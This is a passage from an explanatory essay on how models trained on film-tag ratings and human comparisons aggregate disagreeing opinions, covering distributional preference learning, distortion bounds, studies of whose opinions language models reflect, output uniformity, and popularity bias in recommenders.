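| First case: the 60 raters | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| First case: the 40 raters | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| First case: average | 5.8 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Second case: the 60 raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Second case: the 40 raters | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Second case: average | 7.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Both cases produce the same comparisons, but B has the highest average in one and A in the other. This matters for the tag ratings because they recorded some information about strength, which is lost when a 5 and a 1 are converted into the same comparison as a 5 and a 4.

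Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 raters who like A best claimed that C was funnier than B, B would drop to 80 wins and A would come first with 120. People who rate films for a website have little reason to lie, but the makers of a film might.

### Estimating a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method called distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each item instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns an average μ and a spread s for each item, and treats each person's score as a random draw from a normal distribution. The probability that a beats b is then

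Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two films have averages of 3 and 2 and both spreads are 1, the film with the higher average wins 76% of the time. If both spreads are 3, it wins only 59% of the time. Another version divides the scale into steps and learns a probability for each step, so it can represent a film that people either love or hate.

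The researchers first tested the method on artificial data in which hidden context affected only some items. Ordinary training produced scores that closely followed the Borda count, while the new method correctly gave the affected items a wide spread of scores.

They then used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people compared chatbot answers. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the model wasn't given this information. The researchers measured the effect of hidden context with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. With the normal-distribution version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected that the raters were applying different standards.

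The spread can also be useful for making decisions. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The version with steps did so 32.1% of the time with its average scores, but only 13.4% of the time with a score near the bottom of each answer's range. It judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

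A similar model of film tags could show a user that opinions behind a film's score for "funny" vary widely, but it couldn't explain why. Siththaranjan and colleagues count careless answers as hidden context too, so the method would give identical results for the two groups in the ghost-film example, where one group made random errors and the other had stable disagreements. It also estimates each film's spread separately, so it doesn't record whether the people who love one film are the same people who hate another.

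### How far training can miss what people want

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much is lost when a system learns only from comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each option. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average benefit to the average benefit of what the trained system chooses. A distortion of 2 means that people could get, on average, only half the benefit that was achievable.

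The result depends on a number β, which measures how reliably people choose the option that benefits them more. With β = 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one option and none from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. The difficult case is an option that a few people love and most people find slightly worse than the rest. The comparisons can split evenly, leaving nothing to show that this option would bring the most benefit on average.

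For Borda-style training, the proven upper limit is the square of that number, or about 6.4. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for an option, or a random mixture of options, that no alternative would beat on average. In the three-film example it would choose A, the majority's favourite.

The results are much worse for chatbots, which developers usually train to produce highly rated answers while staying close to their original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can grow exponentially with β under this training. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. Without that mismatch, and with a limit on extreme scores, ordinary training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

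Ranking films doesn't involve this second stage of training, so the milder limits are more relevant to the tags. These limits are also worst cases, and real raters may never come close to them. The newest work, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), examines whether the guarantee can hold for particular groups as well as for the whole population. The groups may overlap but are specified in advance. Applying this to the tags would require information about the raters that the public files mostly lack.

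### Comparisons against majority votes

Pairwise comparisons still have advantages over some other ways of collecting opinions. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023), Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues tested them against a common method in which three people each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment is toxic, and the majority answer becomes the label.

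A majority vote throws away the minority's answers. If two out of three raters call a comment toxic, it gets the same label as one that all three call toxic. People also have different thresholds for applying a label, and asking them to compare items instead avoids this problem.

The researchers simulated 100 raters and 512 items. They combined the comparisons using Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by

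k × (result − expected result),

where k sets the size of the adjustment and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An unexpected win therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one. In the version they used, the expected result comes from a Bradley–Terry model, so this is a way of fitting such a model one comparison at a time.

Comparisons gave more accurate labels than majority votes under most conditions, and their advantage grew as raters' thresholds varied more. When raters differed in how they perceived each item, the two methods were equally accurate with equal numbers of answers, and comparisons were more accurate only with more answers.

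In another test, the simulated raters were prejudiced against items with an irrelevant feature, such as a particular kind of profile picture. The prejudice affected the labels from both methods, but generally much less with comparisons.

These results come from simulations in which opinions about each item cluster around one average, which Narimanzadeh and colleagues treat as the truth. The results therefore don't show that comparisons work well when raters form two opposing camps. The researchers also used 1,640 real comparisons of Twitter conversations, but to find out how many comparisons the method needs, not to test whether it beats majority voting.

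The advantage probably doesn't carry over to the tags, because most tag comparisons combine scores from different people, whose thresholds still affect the result.

### When each film has one rater

Most film-tag pairs have only one rater, so there is usually no majority for the model to learn from. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that when each comparison has at most one rater, Bradley–Terry training ranks a Condorcet winner first if the data contain one. But this is a winner among the collected answers, where each "majority" is one person. If one randomly chosen rater compares A with B in the three-film example, B wins 40% of the time.

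The tags are further from a majority than this, because the two films in a comparison usually have different raters. Suppose the hundred raters give 5 to their favourite film, 3 to the next and 1 to the last, and that one randomly chosen person scores each film. A gets a 5 with probability 60% and a 1 otherwise. B gets a 3 with probability 60% and a 5 otherwise. The possible labels are then:

| Label | How it arises | Probability |
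|---|---|---|
| A is funnier | A gets 5 and B gets 3 | 36% |
| B is funnier | A gets 1 | 40% |
| Tie | Both get 5 | 24% |

B is more likely to win, although 60% of people find A funnier. Luck mostly determines the label for a single pair of films, but a model trains on many films and can learn what similar ones have in common. If the data contain hundreds of films like A and hundreds like B, the model will tend to rank films like B higher. The ranking it learns then reflects the scores of many individuals, but not the majority's opinion.

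What the model learns from the tags is therefore closer to a blend of opinions than to the majority opinion, because the minority also has some influence. In the three-film example, the 40 people who dislike A keep it out of first place. When raters largely agree, as they probably do on many comparisons for tags like "gory", the blend and the majority opinion will be nearly the same. For "funny", the blend could differ from what most people think about a particular pair of films, and even from what anyone thinks about the whole list.

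For tags with fewer films, the ranking may also combine the opinions of very few people. The list for "melancholic" has only 17 films, so a handful of raters could have supplied most of its scores. The model combines their opinions with what it had already learned about melancholic films from text.

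## Whose opinions language models reproduce

A model learns about many films from reviews and discussions before it trains on any tags. This is probably why Llama3-8B could rank films fairly well after further training on only Wikidata facts. If a model's earlier training gave it a majority opinion, the people who supplied the tags may have little influence on its rankings.

Three separate claims can be made about such a model. Suppose 60% of viewers find *Airplane!* funnier than *Annie Hall*, and someone asks a model many times which is funnier. The model gives the most common answer if it usually picks *Airplane!*. It is more uniform than people if it picks the same film nearly every time, even if that film is *Annie Hall*, the minority choice. It is closer to some groups than to others if its answers match, for example, younger viewers' answers better than older viewers'.

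### Early measurements

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. The topics included politics, science and personal relationships, but not taste. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the share of people who chose it, both overall and in 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

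Most of the questions had answers in a natural order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". For a question with N answers, the score is

1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the least movement along the scale that would turn one set of shares into the other. If everyone has to move one step, W is 1. A score of 1 means a perfect match. With only two answers, W is simply the difference between the shares choosing the first answer.

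In the film example, suppose that half the viewers are younger and half are older, and that 80% of the younger ones and 40% of the older ones find *Airplane!* funnier. Three possible models would score as follows:

| Model's answers | All viewers | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *Airplane!* | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| *Airplane!* 60% of the time | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always *Annie Hall* | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

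The model that varies its answers is equally close to both groups, but the one that always gives the most common answer is much closer to younger viewers. Always giving the same answer can therefore be enough to make a model favour one group.

Each of the 60 groups surveyed had opinions closer to the general public's than any of the models did. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, came closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. But these differences were small. The base model davinci scored 0.801 for similarity to people earning less than $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning over $100,000, while text-davinci-003, a model trained on feedback, scored 0.692 and 0.708. The order of the two income groups reversed, but both scores fell by much more than the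 gap between them.

The uniformity of the model's answers probably explains much of that fall. Text-davinci-003 typically gave a single answer a probability above 99%, a level of agreement that groups of people never reach. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each political group's most common answers instead of the full spread, it came close to liberals and moderates. It approved of Joe Biden about 99% of the time, for example, so it exaggerated the typical Democratic view instead of reproducing the range of views among Democrats.

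In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They compared the probabilities one Anthropic model gave to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it, using a similarity measure that ignores the order of the answers. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers most similar to those of Russians.

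One survey question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. The model's preferred answer, a good democracy, was the more common one in the United States but rare in Russia, and the model favored it far more uniformly than people in either country did. Whether a model reproduces the majority opinion therefore depends on which population it is compared with.

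Both studies relied on the probabilities that a model assigns to the next word or letter, which can be misleading. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how often a biased coin came up heads and asked them to flip it. The models' next-letter probabilities were very inaccurate, but the models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. The same happened when models answered surveys as members of particular groups. GPT-4's average distance from the group's real answers, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.55 using next-letter probabilities, 0.28 using 30 written answers and 0.23 using stated percentages. Choosing all answers equally often would have scored 0.36.

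The early studies therefore probably underestimated how much models register disagreement. A model that names the same film every time may still be able to state that viewers split 60 to 40.

### Jokes, films and books

Studies of humour are closer to the film tags. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used records from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which a player completes a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged 4,947 rounds that people had already played. The models picked the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 19% for choosing cards by their general popularity.

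Any two of the models, however, agreed with each other 21% to 45% of the time. Some of this agreement comes from shared preferences for certain subjects. Four of the five models chose jokes about the body in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people, and all five chose fewer jokes about politics and society than people did.

These results are evidence that the models share a fairly uniform sense of humour that differs from the majority's, since they would have matched people slightly better by picking popular cards. The low match with players is harder to interpret because each round records only one person's choice, so the data don't show how often two people would pick the same card. Fettach and colleagues also found no sign that the models matched some demographic groups much better than others, but with 824 identifiable players they could have missed small differences.

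Language models tend to prefer films that critics admire to box-office hits. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred. The 200 films were made up of 80 that critics admire but few people have seen, 80 box-office hits without critical acclaim, and 40 hits that critics also admire. The models chose the little-seen, acclaimed films over the unacclaimed hits in 66% to 88% of direct comparisons, and in all four model families the larger model showed this preference more strongly than the smaller one. *Pather Panchali*, an Indian film from 1955, was among the highest-ranked films, and *The Angry Birds Movie* was among the lowest.

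The strongest single predictor of a model's preference was the film's rating from users of IMDb, a website where the public rates films. The critics' films had a median rating of 7.8 and the hits 7.0. The hits ranked 1.19 standard deviations below films that had both kinds of success, but only 0.15 below after adjusting for ratings, numbers of votes and release dates. The models' preferences may therefore largely reflect those of ordinary viewers, even though they look like a minority taste. However, the people who rate *Pather Panchali* are a self-selected audience, so most people might still prefer *The Angry Birds Movie*. Critical acclaim also made a separate difference, since films with only critical acclaim ranked above films with both kinds of success after the same adjustments.

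Different ways of asking a model which film it preferred produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of about 0.85. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience produced a very different ranking, which correlated with the others at only about 0.3. A model can therefore give one ranking that leans towards critics and another meant for the public. The tag survey's question was similarly ambiguous.

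Meister and colleagues asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a list of 235, based on summaries, and had models answer as Democrats or Republicans. The models matched the groups' answers less well on books than on political questions. They also exaggerated how much Democrats want to read. 25% of the simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% of the real ones.

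None of these studies covered judgments about which film was scarier or which book was darker. A preference between films is more like a judgment about whether a film is "boring" than one about whether it is "scary" or "gory". People probably agree more about "scary" and "gory", and a lean towards critics would matter less for those tags.

### How uniform the answers are

The best-known study of uniformity is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, with 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers to the same request were nearly as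 alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request have a lot in common. They compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The effect is still real, but much smaller than the original baseline suggests.

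Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. This uniformity may not be peculiar to models, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

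*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models with people. The researchers recruited 3,200 participants from 16 identity groups, such as Black women or people with impaired vision, and asked four models from 2023 to answer as members of the same groups. The questions were mostly about social and political matters, such as immigration or what it is like to be a woman in America. On nearly every measure, the models' answers were less varied than those of real members of the group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually fell into only three of them.

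Making GPT-4's choice of words more random turned its answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. When models answered as members of a group, their answers also often resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than what its members wrote. For example, when answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. This resemblance to outsiders' imitations did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, which are closer to rating a film.

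Wang and colleagues blame the flattening on training that rewards the most likely text, but this can't be the whole explanation. The loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the shares in its training data, so learning to predict text should preserve a 60 to 40 split. The minority answer disappears if the model always gives its most probable answer, or if later training makes one answer much more probable.

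Some narrowing also comes from the task of predicting individuals. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with conventional statistical methods at predicting people's survey answers. Both gave less varied answers than real people, since the safest guess about someone you know little about is near the average. The language models were less accurate than the conventional methods but kept more variety. Answers to questions of personal judgement lost the most variety, while answers to partisan questions lost little. If film tags behave like questions of personal judgement, they may lose much of their variety too.

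### Where the opinion enters

A chatbot's training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and preference optimisation trains it to favour the answers that people or another model rated higher. Researchers can measure what each stage contributes by testing the model before and after it.

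Most of the loss of variety seems to come after pretraining. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared a version of Qwen3-14B that had only been pretrained with the finished version, which had also gone through the later stages of training. Each answered 200 questions ten times. The pretrained version gave an average of 9.3 clearly different answers per question, and the finished version gave 3.6. The questions were factual, so some of the lost variety may have been mistakes.

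*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found a similar loss with questions from the World Values Survey. Supervised fine-tuning removed about half the spread in a large Llama model's answers and barely improved its accuracy, while preference optimisation restored a little of the spread. Further training on the survey itself made models 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate, but usually narrowed the spread again and moved them towards always predicting the most common answer. Training on the survey is the closest parallel to tag training, since it also uses people's own answers as labels.

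Less variety in a model's answers can help where people agree. *SimBench* (2025) found that models with later training reproduced people's answers better than base models did where people agreed, but worse where they disagreed. A chatbot may therefore be a good source of rankings for "gory" but a poor one for "funny", since people disagree more about what is funny.

Later training can also change which side a model takes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two sets of example answers and followed their positions on topics such as immigration. With WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers from a small Llama model rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, the share of neutral answers hardly changed and the share of supportive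 ones rose by 15 points. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, so the Llama model probably learned to do the same.

Preference optimisation usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to take the same position. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. Durmus and colleagues had also been surprised to find that the amount of training on human feedback made little difference to whose opinions their model matched.

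In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how a training set's balance affects a model. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, then trained base models on sets where the share of examples giving the Democrats' answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

On questions that the training covered in different words, the models exaggerated the imbalance. For example, if 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' answer, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70% of questions. The pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of counting only the more probable answer, which could itself exaggerate an imbalance. On questions that the training didn't cover, the models shifted in the same direction but less, and making the mixture more lopsided than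 about 70 to 30 had little further effect.

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the lean. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought even completely one-sided models back to the middle, while a common form of preference optimisation changed them little. But the researchers had created these leans through fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that balanced data can remove an opinion a model absorbed from years of film reviews.

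Separating the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning requires a different design. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the fine-tuning sets of models with different pretraining to see whether each tendency stayed with the original model or followed the fine-tuning set. The study concluded that pretraining was the main source and that fine-tuning modified the result. However, it examined reasoning errors rather than opinions, and none of the studies above ran such a swap on matters of taste.

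### What better tags could change

If most of a model's opinions about films come from pretraining, cleaner or more balanced tags would change them little. Even if GroupLens found ten raters for every film, or recruited people who dislike horror, the model would still rank most films according to its pretraining text. Critics and enthusiastic reviewers write much of that text, so they would influence the rankings more than the people who rated the films.

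This is most likely to be true of things unrelated to the tags, such as food, since fine-tuning seems mainly to draw out what the model already knows about them. It is less certain for films outside the tag lists, because Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a bias in the tags could spread to them in a weaker form.

The tags could matter a great deal for films in the lists. Supervised training can change a model's answers to the questions it covers, so replacing one rater's score with a fair average should improve the ranking of those films, even if it doesn't improve the ranking of others.

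To measure how much each source contributes, researchers could collect tag ratings for the same films from horror fans and from people who avoid horror, then train a copy of the same model on each set. They could then compare how the two copies rank films that neither group rated. If the rankings were nearly identical, the opinion would have come mainly from pretraining. Repeating the test with a different base model would show whether the ranking changes with the pretraining.

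## The argument that such representations mislead users

The warning that prompted these questions takes up two sentences at the end of the 2024 study. It concerns subjective features, such as those of films and books. Kumar and colleagues write that people have different points of view, so anyone who uses the representations should know that they "are biased and, at best, can only represent a majority opinion". They don't explain what goes wrong if someone doesn't know this. An argument that the representations mislead people and leave them worse off needs five steps:

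1. People differ about a feature, such as how funny a film is.
2. The representation stores one value for each film and feature.
3. That value follows the majority, or whoever happened to rate the film.
4. Downstream users, meaning the people and programs that rely on the value without seeing the ratings, treat it as a fact or as their own view.
5. Some of them are worse off as a result.

People differ, although part of the variation in their ratings is random error. Kotkov and colleagues calculated how closely a single value for each film-tag pair could match the ratings. On the scale from 1 to 5, the smallest possible average error was 0.19 points. The figure is this low because it includes pairs with only one rating, which a single value can match exactly. For pairs with several ratings, the smallest possible error is about 0.57 points per rating.

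Storing one value is a design choice. Kotkov and colleagues distinguish between predicting how strongly a tag applies to a film and predicting how strongly it applies for a particular user, but they worked only on the first. The file of predicted scores that GroupLens released contains one number from 0 to 1 for each film and tag. A program that loads it can't distinguish a film that everyone finds fairly funny from one that half the audience finds hilarious and the other half finds dull.

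It is less certain that the value follows the majority. It is often closer to a blend of a few raters' opinions, and a language model adds what it learned from text before training on any ratings, so the words "at best" in the warning are important. The argument doesn't depend on the value being a true majority opinion, because a value that reflects a handful of raters could mislead even more people.

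### Movie Tuner

The Tag Genome had a practical use from the start. *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces* (Vig, 2010) describes Movie Tuner, a feature of the MovieLens website that let users ask for a film like one they knew but with more or less of some tag. The page for *Pulp Fiction* showed five tags: action, classic, surreal, nonlinear and disturbing. Each had "less" and "more" buttons and a bar whose length showed how strongly the tag applied. Users could also type in any of about 1,500 other tags. Someone who clicked "more" next to "action" got a list of similar films with more action, and could then add a second request, such as less violence.

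The program looked for films that differed noticeably on the chosen tag but were otherwise fairly similar. Vig points out that someone who wants a film less violent than *Pulp Fiction* will probably be unhappy with *The Sound of Music*. In the three weeks after its launch in July 2010, 1,600 people viewed Movie Tuner and 700 used it to make 7,000 requests. A seven-week trial had 2,531 users. Vig told the Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, that he had started from *Mission: Impossible*, asked for something grittier, more realistic and more intelligent, and found *The Bourne Identity*, which became one of his favourite films.

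Movie Tuner took its values from a regression. A language model trained on tags could also supply them, and Kumar and colleagues mention this kind of system as a use for their representations.

Suppose that most raters find ghosts scarier than human killers, and a viewer who finds killers scarier asks for a film like *The Ring* but less scary. The program might offer *The Silence of the Lambs* because its stored value for "scary" is lower, even though it would frighten her more. She couldn't tell this from the bar on the screen, because its length shows how strongly the tag applies, not how much people agree about it.

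Most users probably know that "scary" is a matter of opinion, but that doesn't tell them whose opinion they are looking at or whether they are likely to share it. The way the data are presented doesn't make this clearer. In announcing their release, jvig (Vig's username) asked whether readers wanted to know "how quirky a particular movie is", as if quirkiness were a fact like running time. Software may also not treat the ratings as opinions. Glowacka and colleagues note that many recommender systems take tag ratings "at face value" and treat them all as equally valid. A program that filters out every film above a certain value for "scary" doesn't account for the fact that the value is an opinion.

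Users also prefer subjective tags like "funny" and "witty" to factual ones, as Vig found by testing explanations of the form "We recommend *Fargo* because it is very quirky and Maria likes quirky movies". When the films were ones they had already seen, over 80% of respondents agreed that the explanations were good overall. Vig used star ratings, not tag ratings, to estimate how strongly a tag applied, so the results are only a rough guide to the Tag Genome. Still, they suggest that shared tag values are good enough for most people most of the time. Vig doesn't report whether the people who didn't agree had unusual tastes.

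### The best single guess

Another objection is that if a system can give only one answer, it should give the one that is right for most people. Suppose 70% of viewers find *Airplane!* funnier than *Annie Hall*. Putting *Airplane!* first is the best option because it is wrong for only 30% of them, compared with 70% for putting *Annie Hall* first and an average of 42% for choosing at random with a 70% chance of *Airplane!* (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

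But tag ratings often can't reveal the majority's answer. If one randomly chosen person decides which film is funnier, there is a 70% chance that the ranking is wrong for 30% of viewers and a 30% chance that it is wrong for 70%. The average is again 42%, so a single rater is no better than choosing at random in proportion to people's opinions. A model that has learned from many similar films may do better.

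The objection also covers only one pair of films at a time. Suppose a system ranks 20 pairs, each of which splits people 70 to 30, and always follows the majority. The average person will disagree with six of the 20 answers. If opinions about each pair are unrelated to opinions about the others, these disagreements are spread fairly evenly, and only about 2% of people disagree with more than half the answers. If the same people are in the minority every time, 30% of people disagree with all 20 answers and everyone else with none.

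A pairwise accuracy of 70% could describe a system that is slightly wrong for everyone or one that is useless for almost a third of its users. Real tastes in comedy probably fall somewhere between these cases, since a person who dislikes slapstick in one film is likely to dislike it in others. The majority's answer may be the best available when an application has no information about its user, but many applications could ask users what they like.

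### When mistakes cost more than an evening

Mistakes about films usually do little harm, since a disappointed viewer loses an evening at most. Some mistakes are also easy to spot. The Star Tribune reported that one of Movie Tuner's tags for *The Social Network*, a film about the founding of Facebook, was "serial killer", and that users could reduce its effect with a few clicks. This objection is a good one for most films, but it is weaker when a parent is choosing a film for a nervous child.

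It is weaker for other things that the same models can rank. Kumar and colleagues gave ten mostly everyday questions to a version of Llama3-8B trained on Wikidata, tags and rocks, including the one about family travel that put a spaceship first. Two others were which of two things is more suitable as a present for a ten-year-old girl, and which of two criteria matters more in choosing a primary school. These were the first ten places:

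| Place | Present | School criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lego | Alumni network |
| 2 | Bicycle | Parents' income |
| 3 | Lip gloss | Academic reputation |
| 4 | Puppy | Nearby shopping centre |
| 5 | AirPods | Swimming pool |
| 6 | Guitar | Breakfast club |
| 7 | Helicopter | Playground |
| 8 | *Famous Five* books | Classroom size |
| 9 | Broom | Parking |
| 10 | Watch | Location |

The other presents, in order, were a goldfish, a salmon, a knife, a crocodile, a coffee mug and the novels of Sidney Sheldon.

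Kumar and colleagues present these lists as evidence that the model often struggles with common sense, and many of the lists' faults are simply errors. It is hard to believe that most parents care more about a primary school's alumni network than about its location. The warning is too optimistic in this case, because the ranking doesn't represent even a majority opinion.

Other entries are harder to classify. Some parents do care how rich the other families at a school are, and might not admit it in a survey. Parents' income could have come second because the model picked up this attitude from text, or because it made another mistake. Ranking lip gloss above a guitar may likewise reflect a common belief about what girls like. Anyone who notices a crocodile ranked above a coffee mug will stop trusting the list, but lip gloss in third place looks reasonable, so readers may accept a social norm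 where they would reject an error. A girl who would rather have the guitar is in the same position as the viewer who prefers *Annie Hall*, except that someone else is choosing for her.

The published examples don't include the same question about a boy, which would help to show whether the model's answer reflected a belief about girls. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives a clearer case. When GPT-4o had to recommend fashion products to new users, it tended to guess their gender from age and job title and suggest products for that gender, such as a men's TAG Heuer watch. If the guess is wrong, the user may feel alienated. But these examples don't show how often such guesses are wrong or how much people mind.

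The model can produce good rankings even when the stakes are high. It ranked cardiac arrest, brain haemorrhage and stroke as the conditions needing the most urgent treatment, and a paper cut as the least urgent. But it ranked drinking alcohol and partying as more important than rest after a marathon. Neither question is largely a matter of opinion, so the danger in these cases comes from error rather than from a majority view.

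It is also unclear what the tags contributed to these lists, because the tag data contain nothing about presents or schools, and Kumar and colleagues don't compare the lists with those from a model that wasn't trained on tags. Llama3-8B is a small model from 2024. The best current models would probably avoid most of its plain errors, though they might still put lip gloss third.

### Whether personalisation corrects the problem

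Recommender systems rarely rely on one ranking for everybody. They learn from each person's ratings, so perhaps they correct a misleading value later on.

Suppose the stored values for "funny" are 0.9 for *Airplane!* and 0.5 for *Annie Hall*. Nora finds *Annie Hall* hilarious and gives it five stars, but she finds *Airplane!* tedious and gives it two. The system behind Vig's explanations estimated how much someone liked a tag from their star ratings of films with that tag. This method could easily underestimate how much Nora likes funny films, because she disagrees with the stored values about which films are funny. It would adjust how much "funny" counts for her but leave the films' stored values unchanged.

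With more tags, a tag-based recommender might still find films Nora enjoys. If *Annie Hall* also scores highly for "witty", the recommender could suggest other witty films. One that ignores tags and looks for people with similar star ratings could also serve her well. The objection therefore has some force for ordinary recommendations, but much less for direct requests. If Nora asks for something funnier than *Annie Hall*, a system like Movie Tuner will use the shared values and may well suggest *Airplane!*.

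Studies of minority tastes give some idea of how well personalisation works in practice. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, used about a million star ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users. They counted a film as popular if it was among the top 20% by number of ratings. The fifth of users with the lowest share of popular films were the "niche" group, and more than half the films they had rated were not popular. For each group, the researchers calculated

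ΔGAP = (GAPᵣ − GAPₚ) / GAPₚ,

where GAPₚ is the average popularity of the films the group had rated, GAPᵣ is the average popularity of the films the system recommended to them, and a film's popularity is the share of all users who rated it. If the group's own films have an average popularity of 10% and the recommended ones 30%, ΔGAP is 2, which means that the recommendations are three times as popular as the group's usual films.

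Niche users had the largest ΔGAP with every algorithm, partly because ΔGAP is relative to the popularity of the films a group already watches. Recommendations with an average popularity of 30% give a ΔGAP of 0.5 to a group whose own films average 20%, and a higher ΔGAP to a group whose own films are less popular. The larger value for niche users still reflects a real mismatch, since the recommendations are further from what they usually watch. But people may enjoy popular films they haven't seen yet, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues did not study how relevant the recommendations were, leaving that for future work.

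Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the analysis with 3,000 users of the music website Last.fm and 352,805 artists. This time they found no clear difference in ΔGAP between the groups, except with an algorithm that recommended the most popular artists to everyone. They also tested four personalised algorithms that predicted how much people listened to each artist, and all four made their largest errors for the least mainstream listeners.

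This is better evidence of harm, but unusual taste alone does not explain the errors. With the most accurate algorithm, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1,000 was 38.5 for the least mainstream group, 30.6 for the middle group and 37.3 for the most mainstream group. Across all four algorithms, the least mainstream group's error was only 3% to 8% higher than the most mainstream group's. Kowald and colleagues suggest that the middle group did best because its members had listened to more artists, about 715 each compared with around 500 in the other groups. The amount of data a system has about a user may matter as much as how unusual the user's taste is.

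Later work on conventional recommenders supports both the general finding and the exceptions. In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025), the users least interested in popular items got the recommendations that least matched their usual choices. But *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes one group of non-mainstream music listeners who got more accurate recommendations than mainstream listeners, and another who got the least accurate of all. A minority can evidently get accurate recommendations if its members like similar things.

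### Recommenders built on language models

The evidence on recommenders that use language models is newer and more mixed. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models often favour popular items less than older systems do, though they can also amplify existing biases. Another survey, *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), adds that what models learn from text may push their recommendations towards mainstream or culturally dominant items.

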